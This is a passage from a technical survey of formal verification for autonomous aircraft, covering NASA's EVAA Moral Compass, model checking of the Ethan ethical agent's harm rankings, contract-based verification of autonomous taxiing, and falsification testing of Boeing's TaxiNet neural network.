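NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) for unmanned aircraft ranks harms differently. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, it puts human safety above property and property above the mission. In some circumstances it may let its own aircraft be destroyed to avoid one with people on board. EVAA grew out of a system that has saved 11 pilots by taking control of F-16 fighters just before they would have hit the ground.

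EVAA consists of separate monitors, each of which checks for one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or the edge of permitted airspace. The monitors usually do not interfere with the mission, but when one predicts that the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary, it requests control. If several request control at once, a central function called the Moral Compass chooses between them.

Mark Skoog, who led the project, explains the decision in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Each monitor uses a set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence of *not* getting control, and the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. Suppose the terrain monitor would turn the aircraft away from some rocks and towards another aircraft, while the traffic monitor would do the opposite. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development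 & Flight Demonstration* associates air collisions with loss of life and ground collisions with loss of property, so the traffic monitor would get control.

Ethan assesses what each available route would risk, while the Moral Compass selects the danger that would be worst to ignore. With the failed brakes, that would presumably be the danger of hitting the manned aircraft, so the monitor for that danger would take control and order a turn. This doesn't settle whether to turn left or right. Skoog's diagram includes an entry for "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", so other monitors can perhaps rule out a turn towards the worker. If they can't, the harder problem of choosing a direction remains.

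The Moral Compass probably handles unlikely harms better. A monitor requests control only when it predicts a boundary is about to be crossed, and its predictions allow for uncertainty in the paths of both the aircraft and the threat. A manned aircraft that was almost clear of the runway might never trigger a monitor. NASA also describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety", although Skoog explains it in terms of consequences and doesn't mention odds.

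Like the Ethan researchers, NASA leaves the content of the policy to others. Skoog stresses that the architecture doesn't dictate how to weight the consequences, and expects a regulator or another authority to supply the rules. These could change with location, so a delivery drone might receive a city's noise and privacy rules as it arrived. This resembles the local computer that Dennis and colleagues had in mind. It also means that a regulator could enter the weights in reverse, the same mistake that appears in the Ethan listing.

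EVAA has had more testing than Ethan. An early version flew on a small drone in 2017, switching control among route following, a no-fly-zone monitor and a ground-collision monitor. The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later version, so they relied on simulators. NASA reports that in simulation it avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well beyond the standards then being considered for small unmanned aircraft.

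None of this testing seems to have involved taxiing or line-up. Skoog lists EVAA's mission functions as take-off, landing, following waypoints, planning routes and missions, and following terrain. Neither that list nor the set of monitors in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* (Hook and Skoog) includes anything specific to moving on the ground. The HQ-90, the drone NASA chose for the later flight tests, takes off vertically, so it doesn't need to line up on a runway.

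Monitors for obstacles and people could in principle work on a taxiway, but they rely on models of how much space the aircraft needs for each avoidance manoeuvre. The team builds these models by testing how the aircraft and its autopilot respond. Ground operations would need new models for steering and braking, and the braking model would be wrong once the brakes failed.

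## Proving that the agent takes the least bad option

NASA's simulations of EVAA covered only the encounters that engineers chose to run. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to cover every way an emergency could unfold for Ethan. In 2013 they proved, for one emergency in flight, that whenever the agent chose a plan that risked some harm, every other plan still available risked something at least as bad. The proof shows that the agent compares its options as its policy requires, but not that the policy is right or that the planner has labelled the options correctly.

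### The property

In a general form, with r standing for any rank, the property is

□ (B chosenPlanRisks(r) → B everyUntriedPlanRisks(r or worse))

or, in words: always, if the agent believes that its chosen plan risks a harm of some rank, it believes that every plan it hasn't tried risks a harm at least as bad. The property ignores plans that the agent has already tried, because an agent whose safest plan has failed must be free to try a worse one.

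The scenario they checked was the erratic intruder, the aircraft that stays on a head-on course after Ethan turns right. Ethan counts the turn as successful only if its detect-and-avoid sensor stops reporting the intruder. Otherwise, the stand-in planner supplies three more plans:

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the turn-right rule | 2 |
| Return to base | Hitting another aircraft | 4 |
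| Make an emergency landing | Breaking the 500-foot rule, hitting something on the ground, hitting another aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

Dennis and colleagues wrote one formula for each of the four harms. With more readable names, the formula for hitting something on the ground is

□ (B concern(hitObject) → B othersViolate([hitObject, hitAircraft]))

The agent believes "concern(hitObject)" when its chosen plan risks hitting an object. It believes "othersViolate" when every untried plan risks at least one harm on the list in brackets. The list gets shorter as the harm gets worse:

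| If the chosen plan risks | Every untried plan must risk at least one of |
|---|---|
| Breaking the turn-right rule | All four harms |
| Breaking the 500-foot rule | Breaking the 500-foot rule, hitting an object, hitting an aircraft |
| Hitting an object | Hitting an object, hitting an aircraft |
| Hitting an aircraft | Hitting an aircraft |

### Beliefs added for the checker

Agent JPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs, but it had no terms for the harms a plan might cause. So the researchers changed Ethan to store beliefs about which plans currently apply, which ones it has tried for the present goal, and which harms each plan risks. A few extra rules use these beliefs to search for an untried plan that risks nothing on the list, and "othersViolate" is true if they find none.

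The researchers called it undesirable to add beliefs only for verification, because those beliefs could affect what the program does. For example, a programmer might later write a plan whose guard depends on one of them. But deleting them before flight would leave the aircraft running slightly different code from the program that Agent JPF had checked.

Adding terms for plans and harms to the property language would be a cleaner solution, but the researchers considered this outside the scope of their work.

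### What the four formulas prove

In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any plan might succeed or fail. The checker explored every order in which the agent might then attempt the plans. All four formulas held. Checking each one took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and explored 54 states, whereas VEC123's repaired fuel property had taken almost two hours and 365 states. Ethan's program was small, with one ordinary manoeuvre and three escape plans, and Dennis and colleagues did not settle how well the method would scale.

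The four formulas would miss some bad choices. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. Both options risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing also risks two other harms, so choosing it breaks the policy. All four formulas still hold, because every list includes hitting an aircraft, the harm that returning to base risks.

Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. For this scenario, one could be (as an illustration)

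□ (A emergencyLanding → B alreadyTried(returnToBase))

The formulas can also catch a mistake in the ranking, because they list the harms by name. The printed program for the brake failure has its ranks reversed, and a property that read the ranks from that program would pass. But suppose an engineer writes a formula for the same scenario from the ranking in the paper's text:

□ (B concern(hitMannedAircraft) → B othersViolate([hitMannedAircraft]))

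With the ranks reversed, the agent continues towards the manned aircraft although a left turn would avoid it. The formula fails, and the checker reports an error. The list in the formula repeats part of the ranking, so the check works unless someone makes the same mistake in both places.

It isn't clear whether anyone has model checked the brake failure. The 2013 paper reports results only for the intruder. Dennis, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides from 2023, includes the brake failure, but none of the three model-checking exercises she lists for the aircraft is tied to that scenario:

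| What the checker varied | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|
| The harms each plan risks, in every combination | The aircraft always chooses the least unethical plan |
| Which plans are available | The aircraft lands on a road only if there is no field to land in |
| Whether each plan succeeds | The aircraft always chooses the least unethical plan |

Varying the harms tests the comparison rule most thoroughly, because the plans are unnamed and can carry any labels. With four possible harms, each plan can have 16 sets of labels, so three plans can have 4,096 combinations, including the one in the brake-failure scenario. Checking them all with the line-up policy would cover the agent's choice between the three routes in that scenario without a runway model.

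### Every combination of landing sites

The exercise that varied the available plans used the low-fuel scenario, in which the aircraft had chosen an empty road rather than either of two fields, one with people in it and one with power lines.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a version with a fourth site, an empty field that risks nothing. They also simplify the labels, so that the road and the power lines each risk only damage to property. The model checker tried any combination of available sites, and the researchers checked that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field, "and so on". With at least one site available, there are 15 combinations:

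| Sites available | Combinations | Best choice under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | The empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the power-line field or both | 6 | The road or the power-line field |
| Only the field with people | 1 | The field with people |

In two of the six combinations in the middle row, both the road and the power-line field are available, and they rank equally under the simplified labels. Under the 2013 labels, the road ranked higher because landing near the power lines also risked hitting an object on the ground. A proof that the agent follows its ranking wouldn't reveal that the new labels had lost this distinction. Checking a requirement such as "never land near power lines if a road is free" could reveal it, because the ranking no longer favors the road.

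### What to prove when people disagree

Engineers can't prove that an ethical agent always does the right thing if they can't say what the right thing is, because they can't write a formula that requires it. Dennis and Fisher explain the difficulty with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People don't agree on the right answer to many such problems.

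One reply is that the system's stakeholders can approve an explicit ranking of their values. On this view, a program that uses that ranking is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

Dennis and Fisher argue against this by citing a mistake from their own work. They had helped to program a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. It used the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The model assigned people's safety a value of 10, and "lights on" a value of −1 because lighting uses resources.

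At night, people needed the lights to find their way out. The program therefore treated "lights on" as a bad consequence that led to a good one, and wouldn't carry out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed this problem in a model that looked straightforward. When the researchers first published the system, they couldn't agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so the light itself is no longer a bad means to a good end.

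Ethan's ranking is much easier to read than the rules for double effect, so approval of it should count for more. But people can approve a simple ranking without seeing its consequences. A regulator might agree that hitting a manned aircraft is worse than hitting a person, without realising that the autonomous aircraft could steer towards a worker to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a manned aircraft.

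Dennis and Fisher recommend checking that the program follows its ethical rules and also checking the rules themselves against specific scenarios. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. For the aircraft, their scenarios involved the landing sites. Engineers can do this without solving the trolley problem, because they can choose cases where the right answer is clear.

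This seems like a sensible approach for a regulator, but policies that agree on easy cases may disagree on hard ones. Two policies could both prefer an empty field to a crowded one and still differ on whether to endanger a worker or a manned aircraft. The approach also depends on someone thinking of the relevant scenarios, and nobody had foreseen that the cost of lighting would matter in a fire.

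In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) suggest translating formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them. This could make approval more meaningful, because "If the left side is clear, the aircraft won't turn towards a person" is easier to judge than a column of ranks.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes another way to test a policy, an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choices with those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. This test could reveal choices that nobody would defend, but where ethicists disagree, the result would depend on which ethicist the testers asked.

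Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that adapts to its users' values could re-check itself against standard scenarios and raise an alert if those values appeared to conflict with standard ethics. An aircraft that receives local rules when it enters a city could run the same check before accepting them, which might catch a list that someone had entered in reverse order.

### Good choices and bad outcomes

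An agent can pick the best available option and still fail to prevent harm. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies this with a simulated robot that tries to stop two simulated humans from falling into a hole. The robot and the humans moved on a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

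The researchers wrote a property much like Ethan's. It required that the robot select an action that would leave a human in the hole only if every other action would also leave a human there. But they couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in.

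The researchers hadn't necessarily expected this proof to succeed for both humans, since the robot might have to choose between them. It succeeded because the robot always moved first to the far corner of the grid. From there, whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked its path to one of them. Choosing randomly between equally good first moves would have changed the result. The property therefore held partly because of how the researchers had set up the robot's movement, which is a good reason to investigate successful proofs as well as failed ones.

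(The robot study also handled the extra information for the checker more neatly. The simulated environment supplied facts such as "this human is in danger", which the checker could read but which had no effect on the program's execution.)

The proofs for Ethan also take the planner's labels as given. Dennis and Fisher surveyed ethical reasoning systems, including Ethan, in 2018 and observed that the published case studies either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or received the information ready-made. The proofs therefore provide little evidence of how often an aircraft's labels would be accurate.

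The list of harms can also be incomplete. In the intruder scenario, the emergency-avoidance list has entries for objects on the ground and other aircraft, but none for people. Unless the planner counts people as objects, an agent could choose a landing site full of people over an empty one and still satisfy all four formulas.

Overlapping flight phases would be a problem for the proof as well as for the agent. If the phases' lists contain different harms, "at least as bad" may have no meaning, and an engineer would have to decide how to combine the lists before anyone could check the property.

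### Ties, probabilities and forbidden actions

*Formal Raising* cites the Ethan work and accepts the same limits, since its guarantees depend on the chosen ranking and on an accurate description of the situation. Its main addition is to report ties. If two actions break the same number of rules at every rank, its demonstration program reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. A person can then choose, or the program can apply some other goal. *Formal Raising* argues that hiding the tie behind an arbitrary choice would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

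An aircraft without brakes can't wait for a person to break a tie, so engineers could look for ties before the flight by having a model checker try every combination of labels. For each tie they find, they could add a distinction to the policy or decide that either option is acceptable.

*Formal Raising* also proposes comparing whole sequences of actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* does this with probabilities, and notes that the plan ranking by Dennis and colleagues assumes that outcomes are certain. Its main example is a diabetic man who has lost his insulin and could take some from a neighbour. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, and his next delivery is two hours away, so his chance of surviving the wait is 16%. A program that evaluated one hour at a time would greatly underestimate the danger of waiting.

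An aircraft on a runway faces a similar problem if a turn avoids one vehicle but leads towards another. To cover this case, the least-bad property would have to compare the probabilities of harm over the whole manoeuvre. The robot study took a step towards this by exporting its program's model from Agent JPF to PRISM to calculate how likely each human was to fall into the hole.

For ground operations, Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* adapts a 2016 aircraft example by Dennis and colleagues to an unmanned aircraft that must taxi past obstacles and take off. The paper labels each action obligatory, permissible or forbidden, but does not rank harms. Before the model checker runs, an algorithm removes the transitions it classifies as inadmissible because of a forbidden action, and adds a loop in which the aircraft stays where it is.

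With 40 obstacles, the model checker NuSMV checked each property in less than 0.12 seconds. Many of the properties stated that a suitable path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. Verifying such a property shows that take-off is possible in the model, but not that the aircraft will choose that path.

This approach is fast and may work well when the aircraft can always stop. Like Arkin's governor, it doesn't suit the brake failure. With every direction forbidden, the model would keep the aircraft where it was, but an aircraft without brakes can't stop.

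## Following a taxi route and stopping at the hold-short line

In Ghosh and Smith's model, stopping took no distance, so an aircraft could be held where it was. A real aircraft taxiing at 19 knots needs tens of metres to stop, and in that distance its software has to recognise the hold-short line, decide to stop and apply the brakes. Separate components do these jobs, often from different suppliers, and each can work as its maker intended while the aircraft still rolls onto the runway. One remedy is to specify what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees, then prove that components meeting these specifications will together stop the aircraft at the line.

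Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, applied compositional methods to a general aviation aircraft that taxis from a gate to the start of a runway. Human pilots use the same airport, and the researchers ruled out changing it to suit the aircraft. The aircraft therefore has to navigate with ordinary sensors, such as GPS and a camera that sees the painted markings. The researchers wanted to learn where the methods are still hard to use, so they did not try to write a complete set of requirements.

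### From a take-off command to the brakes

The aircraft receives a single command specifying a take-off point. The route generator uses this command, a map of the airport and the aircraft's estimated position to pick a series of taxiway segments. The trajectory generator turns that route into a path along the centreline, with a speed for each point. It cuts the path at every hold-short line, so each piece begins and ends at zero speed. The trajectory follower then controls the throttle, steering and brakes to stay on the path, using position estimates from a state estimator.

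When the follower finishes a piece, it sends "trajectory done" to the trajectory generator, which replies with the next piece. After the last piece, the trajectory generator sends "route done" to the route generator, which reports completion to whoever gave the original command.

The planning components receive only the estimated position, but the safety requirements apply to the real one. VEC123's clearance properties covered only the agent's beliefs. Pinto and colleagues instead use x for the true coordinate and x̂ for the estimate, and require a component to limit the difference between them.

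### Contracts

A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee. In *OCRA*, Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta define the assumption as a property that a component's environment must satisfy, and the guarantee as one that the component must satisfy in response. The environment includes the other components as well as the outside world. If the assumption fails, the component does not have to satisfy the guarantee.

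The route generator, for example, assumes that the map is valid and that some route connects the start to the take-off point. It guarantees a route between them that uses only segments on the map and has no gaps. The rest of the system assumes that the route has no gaps and guarantees that the aircraft will follow its centreline.

Engineers need to check two things before they can rely on a set of contracts:

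1. If every component keeps its guarantee, the aircraft as a whole keeps its own.
2. Each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and from what the whole aircraft is allowed to assume.

Neither check looks inside a component, so a manufacturer could replace the camera without repeating the proof, as long as the new camera keeps the old contract. But the checks also don't show that any real component *can* keep its contract. The route-following part, as printed, promises that the real aircraft will pass near every point of the route, yet assumes only that the route starts at the aircraft's estimated position. If the aircraft were actually at another gate, no software could keep that promise, and the proof would still pass. (The lower-level contracts deal with this by limiting the estimator's error.)

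### Thirty-five metres

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the study. An aircraft travels at speed v, its brakes take a time t to respond after its sensors recognise the line, and it then slows at a rate a. It must recognise the line from a distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s (just over 19 knots), with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Three contracts could share the work:

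| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The line is visible | It recognises the line at least 35 m ahead of the nose |
| Planning | Sensing reports the line at 35 m or more, and speed is at most 10 m/s | Braking starts within 1 s, at least 25 m before the line |
| Control | Planning orders braking at least 25 m before the line | Speed never exceeds 10 m/s, and the aircraft slows by at least 2 m/s² when braking |

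Together they guarantee that the aircraft stops before any visible line. The margin is zero, so any shortfall puts the nose over it:

| | Distance needed | Distance available | Speed at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts kept | 35 m | 35 m | 0 |
| Sensing manages only 30 m | 35 m | 30 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Braking is halved to 1 m/s² | 60 m | 35 m | 7.1 m/s |

If sensing gives only 30 metres of warning, it violates its contract, and the aircraft stops 5 metres past the hold-short line even though the brakes work perfectly. Slowing to 9.1 m/s would prevent the overrun.

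Halving the braking violates the control contract, although sensing still meets its own. The aircraft stops 25 metres past the hold-short line, which could well be on the runway. To stop at the line, it would have to taxi at 7.4 m/s or recognise the line from 60 metres away. Either change requires rewriting and rechecking at least two contracts.

Contracts can make it clear which supplier has to fix a problem, but only if their assumptions are complete. Suppose the aircraft braked poorly because the taxiway was wet. If the control contract assumed a dry surface, the brake supplier met the contract, and the mistake was sending the aircraft out in conditions that nobody had promised to handle. The contract in the table makes no such assumption, so the brake supplier is at fault.

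Some airports also warn of a runway's hold-short line with yellow dashes, which may run along both sides of the centreline for up to 150 feet (46 metres) before the line, according to the FAA's *Chapter 2. Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids*. If the software recognised the dashes as the aircraft reached them, the aircraft could stop before the line if it needed 35 metres, but not if it needed 60. The dashes are mostly at larger commercial airports, so a general aviation aircraft couldn't rely on them. The airport map is a better backup, because it shows where the lines are before the aircraft moves.

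### What the researchers proved

Pinto and colleagues gave the aircraft three requirements: follow the centreline, stop short of hold-short lines, and stay below set speed and acceleration limits. They formalised the first in full. They also checked the order of messages between components, which they modelled separately so that they could use a suitable tool for each problem.

| Requirement | How far they took it | Tool |
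|---|---|---|
| Every take-off command eventually gets a "done" reply | Contracts checked | OCRA |
| The aircraft stays within a set distance of the centreline | Contracts checked | An SMT solver |
| The aircraft stops short of the line | Sketched as a possible extra guarantee | – |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | Stated in words | – |

OCRA checks contracts written in temporal logic. An SMT solver searches for values that make a set of logical statements all true. To check that a conclusion follows from its premises, an engineer uses the solver to search for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. The proof succeeds if no such case exists.

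The hold-short guarantee would need more work before anyone tried to prove it. The printed formula requires that if a segment ends at a hold-short line, the aircraft's speed is zero somewhere on that segment, at least a distance β before the end. An aircraft parked at the gate already has zero speed, so if its first segment leads straight to the line, it satisfies the formula before it moves and could then cross the line without stopping. A safer version would require the aircraft to stop within the last few metres before the line.

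The printed contracts also don't require the trajectory generator to wait for clearance from the tower. It can send the next piece as soon as it receives "trajectory done" at a hold-short line, so the aircraft would stop at the line and then continue across it. In the VEC123 study, by contrast, the agent had to believe it had clearance before lining up.

The researchers also didn't formally combine the message proof with the centreline proof, which they list as a gap. This could matter because a follower that reported "done" halfway along the taxiway and then completed the trip would satisfy both properties as printed.

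### Any number of lines, and errors that add up

A route may cross one or more runways, and each hold-short line adds another exchange of messages. Pinto and colleagues used induction to cover any number of lines. They showed that the message contracts hold for a route with no hold-short lines, and that if they hold for n lines, they also hold for n + 1. If an airport never needs more than five stops, engineers could instead check each number from zero to five. For the aircraft's movement, they argue in the same way that each piece ends with the aircraft at rest and a limited position error, as the next piece requires.

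The control contracts compare the aircraft with a simple model of a car. They require the follower to keep this model close to the path, and they assume that the real aircraft will behave much like the model. The two errors add up, so if the model stays within 0.6 metres of the path and the aircraft within 0.2 metres of the model, the aircraft stays within 0.8 metres of the path (the numbers are an illustration). For the equations of motion, the researchers point to KeYmaera, a tool for proving properties of systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous movement (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015, *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*).

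### What it cost

The study gives no running times. The main burden was the modelling, which the researchers found took a lot of effort even for this simplified system. The solvers have no built-in representation of a taxiway map, a route or a path, so the researchers had to build each from basic logic. When a check fails, the tool's output no longer resembles the original contracts, which makes it hard to tell which contract to change.

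Adding obstacles could mean rebuilding the model from scratch. If a truck blocks the taxiway, the follower needs a reply other than "done" to report that it has stopped. The route generator may also need to find another route, and a new "blocked" message could cross with a "done" already on its way.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a tool to calculate what sensing must guarantee, instead of asking an engineer to guess. They modelled the controller and the aircraft and allowed the position estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. The tool then worked out which estimates would keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and turned no more than 35 degrees from it.

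An estimate of the aircraft's position and heading can be wrong and still be safe. Dividing position and heading into three bands each gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine are safe, including one that wrongly puts it in the middle of the taxiway. All three make the controller turn left. Calculating the safe estimates took 0.079 seconds with three position bands and 81.5 seconds with 101.

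They considered it infeasible to prove that a camera and a neural network would always meet such a requirement. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) add that contracts can't be used to measure how safe the aircraft is when a component fails to meet one. In the stopping example, a contract wouldn't distinguish between a camera that fails to meet it once a year and one that fails every morning.

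### The route the tower asked for

Pinto and colleagues' route generator may select any route to the take-off point. At an airport with a control tower, however, the controller assigns the route, and an aircraft that takes a different one is a hazard even if it stays on the centreline.

An earlier design from the University of Michigan and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace starts with the controller's instruction. Zhang, Poupart-Lafarge and colleagues, in *A software architecture for autonomous taxiing of aircraft*, divided the software into four layers so that engineers could check each against its own share of the FAA's rules:

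| Layer | Job | Evidence in the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Route validation | Turn the tower's instruction into a list of taxiway segments | Tests on airports of different sizes |
| Path planner | Place waypoints along the centreline | A demonstration in the X-Plane simulator |
| Controllers | Manage speed and steering | Simulation, with a search for steering failures |
| Sensing | Locate the aircraft | Simulated GPS with added noise; cameras left for later |

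At Ann Arbor airport, the tower might tell an aircraft to take taxiways C, B, A and A3 to runway 6. The instruction leaves out where to turn and in which direction. The route validator searches the map for every route that fits the instruction. If it finds exactly one, it passes that route on. If it finds none, or more than one, it reports an error so that the pilot can ask the tower to clarify.

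An ordinary route planner could plan a U-turn, which an aircraft can't make on a taxiway. To prevent this, the Michigan map records where the aircraft came from as well as where it is. "At junction AB, having come from BC" is a different state from "at junction AB, having come from AC", and neither state lets the aircraft go back the way it came. The software also removes taxiways that are too small for the aircraft, using the FAA's eight size groups, and engineers can delete individual turns that are too tight.

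The 2020 study only tested the route validator. In *Verification of an Airport Taxiway Path-Finding Algorithm*, He, Du and colleagues then rewrote it in a form that was easier to verify and proved it correct with Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also ran the new version on the maps of three airports, including Detroit's large international airport. The code and proofs came to 2,400 lines.

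They proved that every route the software returns starts and ends in the right place, has no gaps, and follows the tower's list of taxiways in order, but not that the software finds every such route. If an ambiguous instruction fits two routes and the software misses one, it will return the other as the only possibility. The proof also leaves out the filter for tight turns, although He and colleagues expect the result to carry over.

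### Two searches for a steering failure

Zhang and colleagues tested the steering with falsification, a directed search through simulated runs for one that breaks a requirement. The aircraft had to stay within 1 metre of the centreline for 3 seconds on a straight taxiway. They first tried 441 combinations of starting position and heading with accurate position data. For the starts that passed, they then used two search tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, to look for sensor errors that would make the steering fail, including position errors of up to half a metre.

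One controller simply steered in proportion to the error. The other three predicted the aircraft's movement over different lengths of time:

| Controller | Failed without sensor errors | Failed in total, S-TaLiRo | Failed in total, Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 14% | 46% | 100% |
| Predicts 0.2 s ahead | 52% | 54% | 79% |
| Predicts 0.5 s ahead | 13% | 19% | 100% |
| Predicts 2 s ahead | 11% | 44% | 100% |

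(The first column comes from the S-TaLiRo runs. The Breach runs gave slightly different figures, apparently because X-Plane doesn't always produce the same movement from the same start.)

The controller that predicts 0.5 seconds ahead performed best under S-TaLiRo, but Breach made it fail from every starting point. S-TaLiRo searches partly at random, while Breach begins with extreme cases, such as an error that stays at its maximum throughout the run. That fault seems realistic, since a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by the same amount all day. With the permitted errors halved, the same controller failed from 18% of starting points under S-TaLiRo and 39% under Breach, the best result of the four controllers in both tests.

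These searches are tests rather than proofs, and none of them covered stopping at a hold-short line. The speed controllers target 5 m/s on straight taxiways and 2 m/s on curves, but their published descriptions give no rule for hold-short lines. At 5 m/s, the aircraft in the stopping example would need 11 metres to stop instead of 35, so taxiing slowly solves much of the problem.

The FAA recommends applying brakes intermittently to avoid wear and overheating. When the speed controller did not do this, the simulated aircraft unexpectedly got flat tyres during repeated runs. A contract that guaranteed only a minimum deceleration would miss this problem, because the brakes could meet that minimum on every stop until a tyre failed.

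### Vehicles and other aircraft

Both taxi studies left out obstacles. GPS gives an aircraft's position but doesn't detect a fuel truck in front of it, and the FAA warns that being centred on the taxiway line doesn't guarantee that the wingtips will clear other objects.

*SAFE-TAXI* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for several unmanned aircraft taxiing at once. A central planner sets the order in which they cross an intersection, normally first come, first served, and gives each a time slot. Each aircraft then follows its own path while its controller monitors for anything unplanned.

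The controller calculates a safety margin from the distance to each obstacle and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. For example, if the limit were 20% per step, a margin of 100 could fall to 80, then 64, then about 51, but never below zero. This works only if the aircraft can brake or turn hard enough to obey the limit, a guarantee much like the control contract in the stopping example.

Pant and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a small fixed-wing aircraft called Night Vapor. Their planner handles each intersection separately, and they leave conflicts across several intersections to future work. At a busy airport, an aircraft waiting its turn at one intersection could block the intersection behind it.

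## Boeing's neural network for following the runway centreline

The taxi contracts in the previous section need a position estimate whose error stays within a known limit. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet estimates position with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from example images rather than following hand-written rules. In simulated tests in 2020, it kept to the centreline as required in only 55% of runs, and retraining raised that to 86%. Researchers have since proved that similar systems stay on the runway, but each proof assumes a limit on what the camera can see or on how wrong the network can be.

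### From an image to a steering angle

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the centreline. A conventional, hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

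The controller needs both the aircraft's position relative to the centreline and its heading. An aircraft two metres right of the centreline should steer left if it is pointing straight ahead, but if it is already pointing well to the left, steering further left would carry it across the centreline.

(Both "errors" describe the aircraft, not the network. If the aircraft is three metres off the centreline and the network reports one metre, the cross-track error is three metres and the network is wrong by two.)

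Researchers have studied networks of very different sizes for this job, and a result for one doesn't automatically apply to another. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a TaxiNet with 24 layers that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial partner's similar system, which has about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters. Some of the proofs below use a much smaller network that reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, so its input is 128 numbers, compared with 216,000 for the 24-layer network.

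### Four thousand runs in X-Plane

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification. Boeing gave the team at Berkeley the network without saying which images had trained it, so the team didn't know in advance where its gaps might be. (Boeing revealed the training details after the first round of experiments. The team then trained its own copy and repeated everything, and the figures below come from that second round.)

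The researchers described the tests in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A Scenic program sets out what may vary and how likely each value is, and every run draws a fresh combination:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Sideways position | Up to 8 m left or right of the centreline |
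| Distance along the runway | Up to 2,000 m |
| Heading | Up to 30 degrees from the centreline |

The program also ruled out combinations such as rain from a clear sky. For each sampled set of conditions, X-Plane generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion while TaxiNet steered it for 30 seconds.

Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, or □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error in metres. An aircraft that starts 8 metres away breaks this immediately, so for most tests the researchers used a weaker version:

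◇≤10s □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then stay there until the run ends.

VerifAI gives each run a score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. The size of the score shows by how much the run passed or failed. A search can use these scores to move towards worse conditions, but random sampling was enough to find many failures in TaxiNet. In more than 4,000 runs drawn at random, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway entirely.

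### Dim mornings, a crossing runway and a shadow

To find out why, Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each quantity. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, with scores near −30, meaning roughly 30 metres beyond the limit. On the airport map, a second runway crosses the first at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images both the centreline and the edge markings disappear there.

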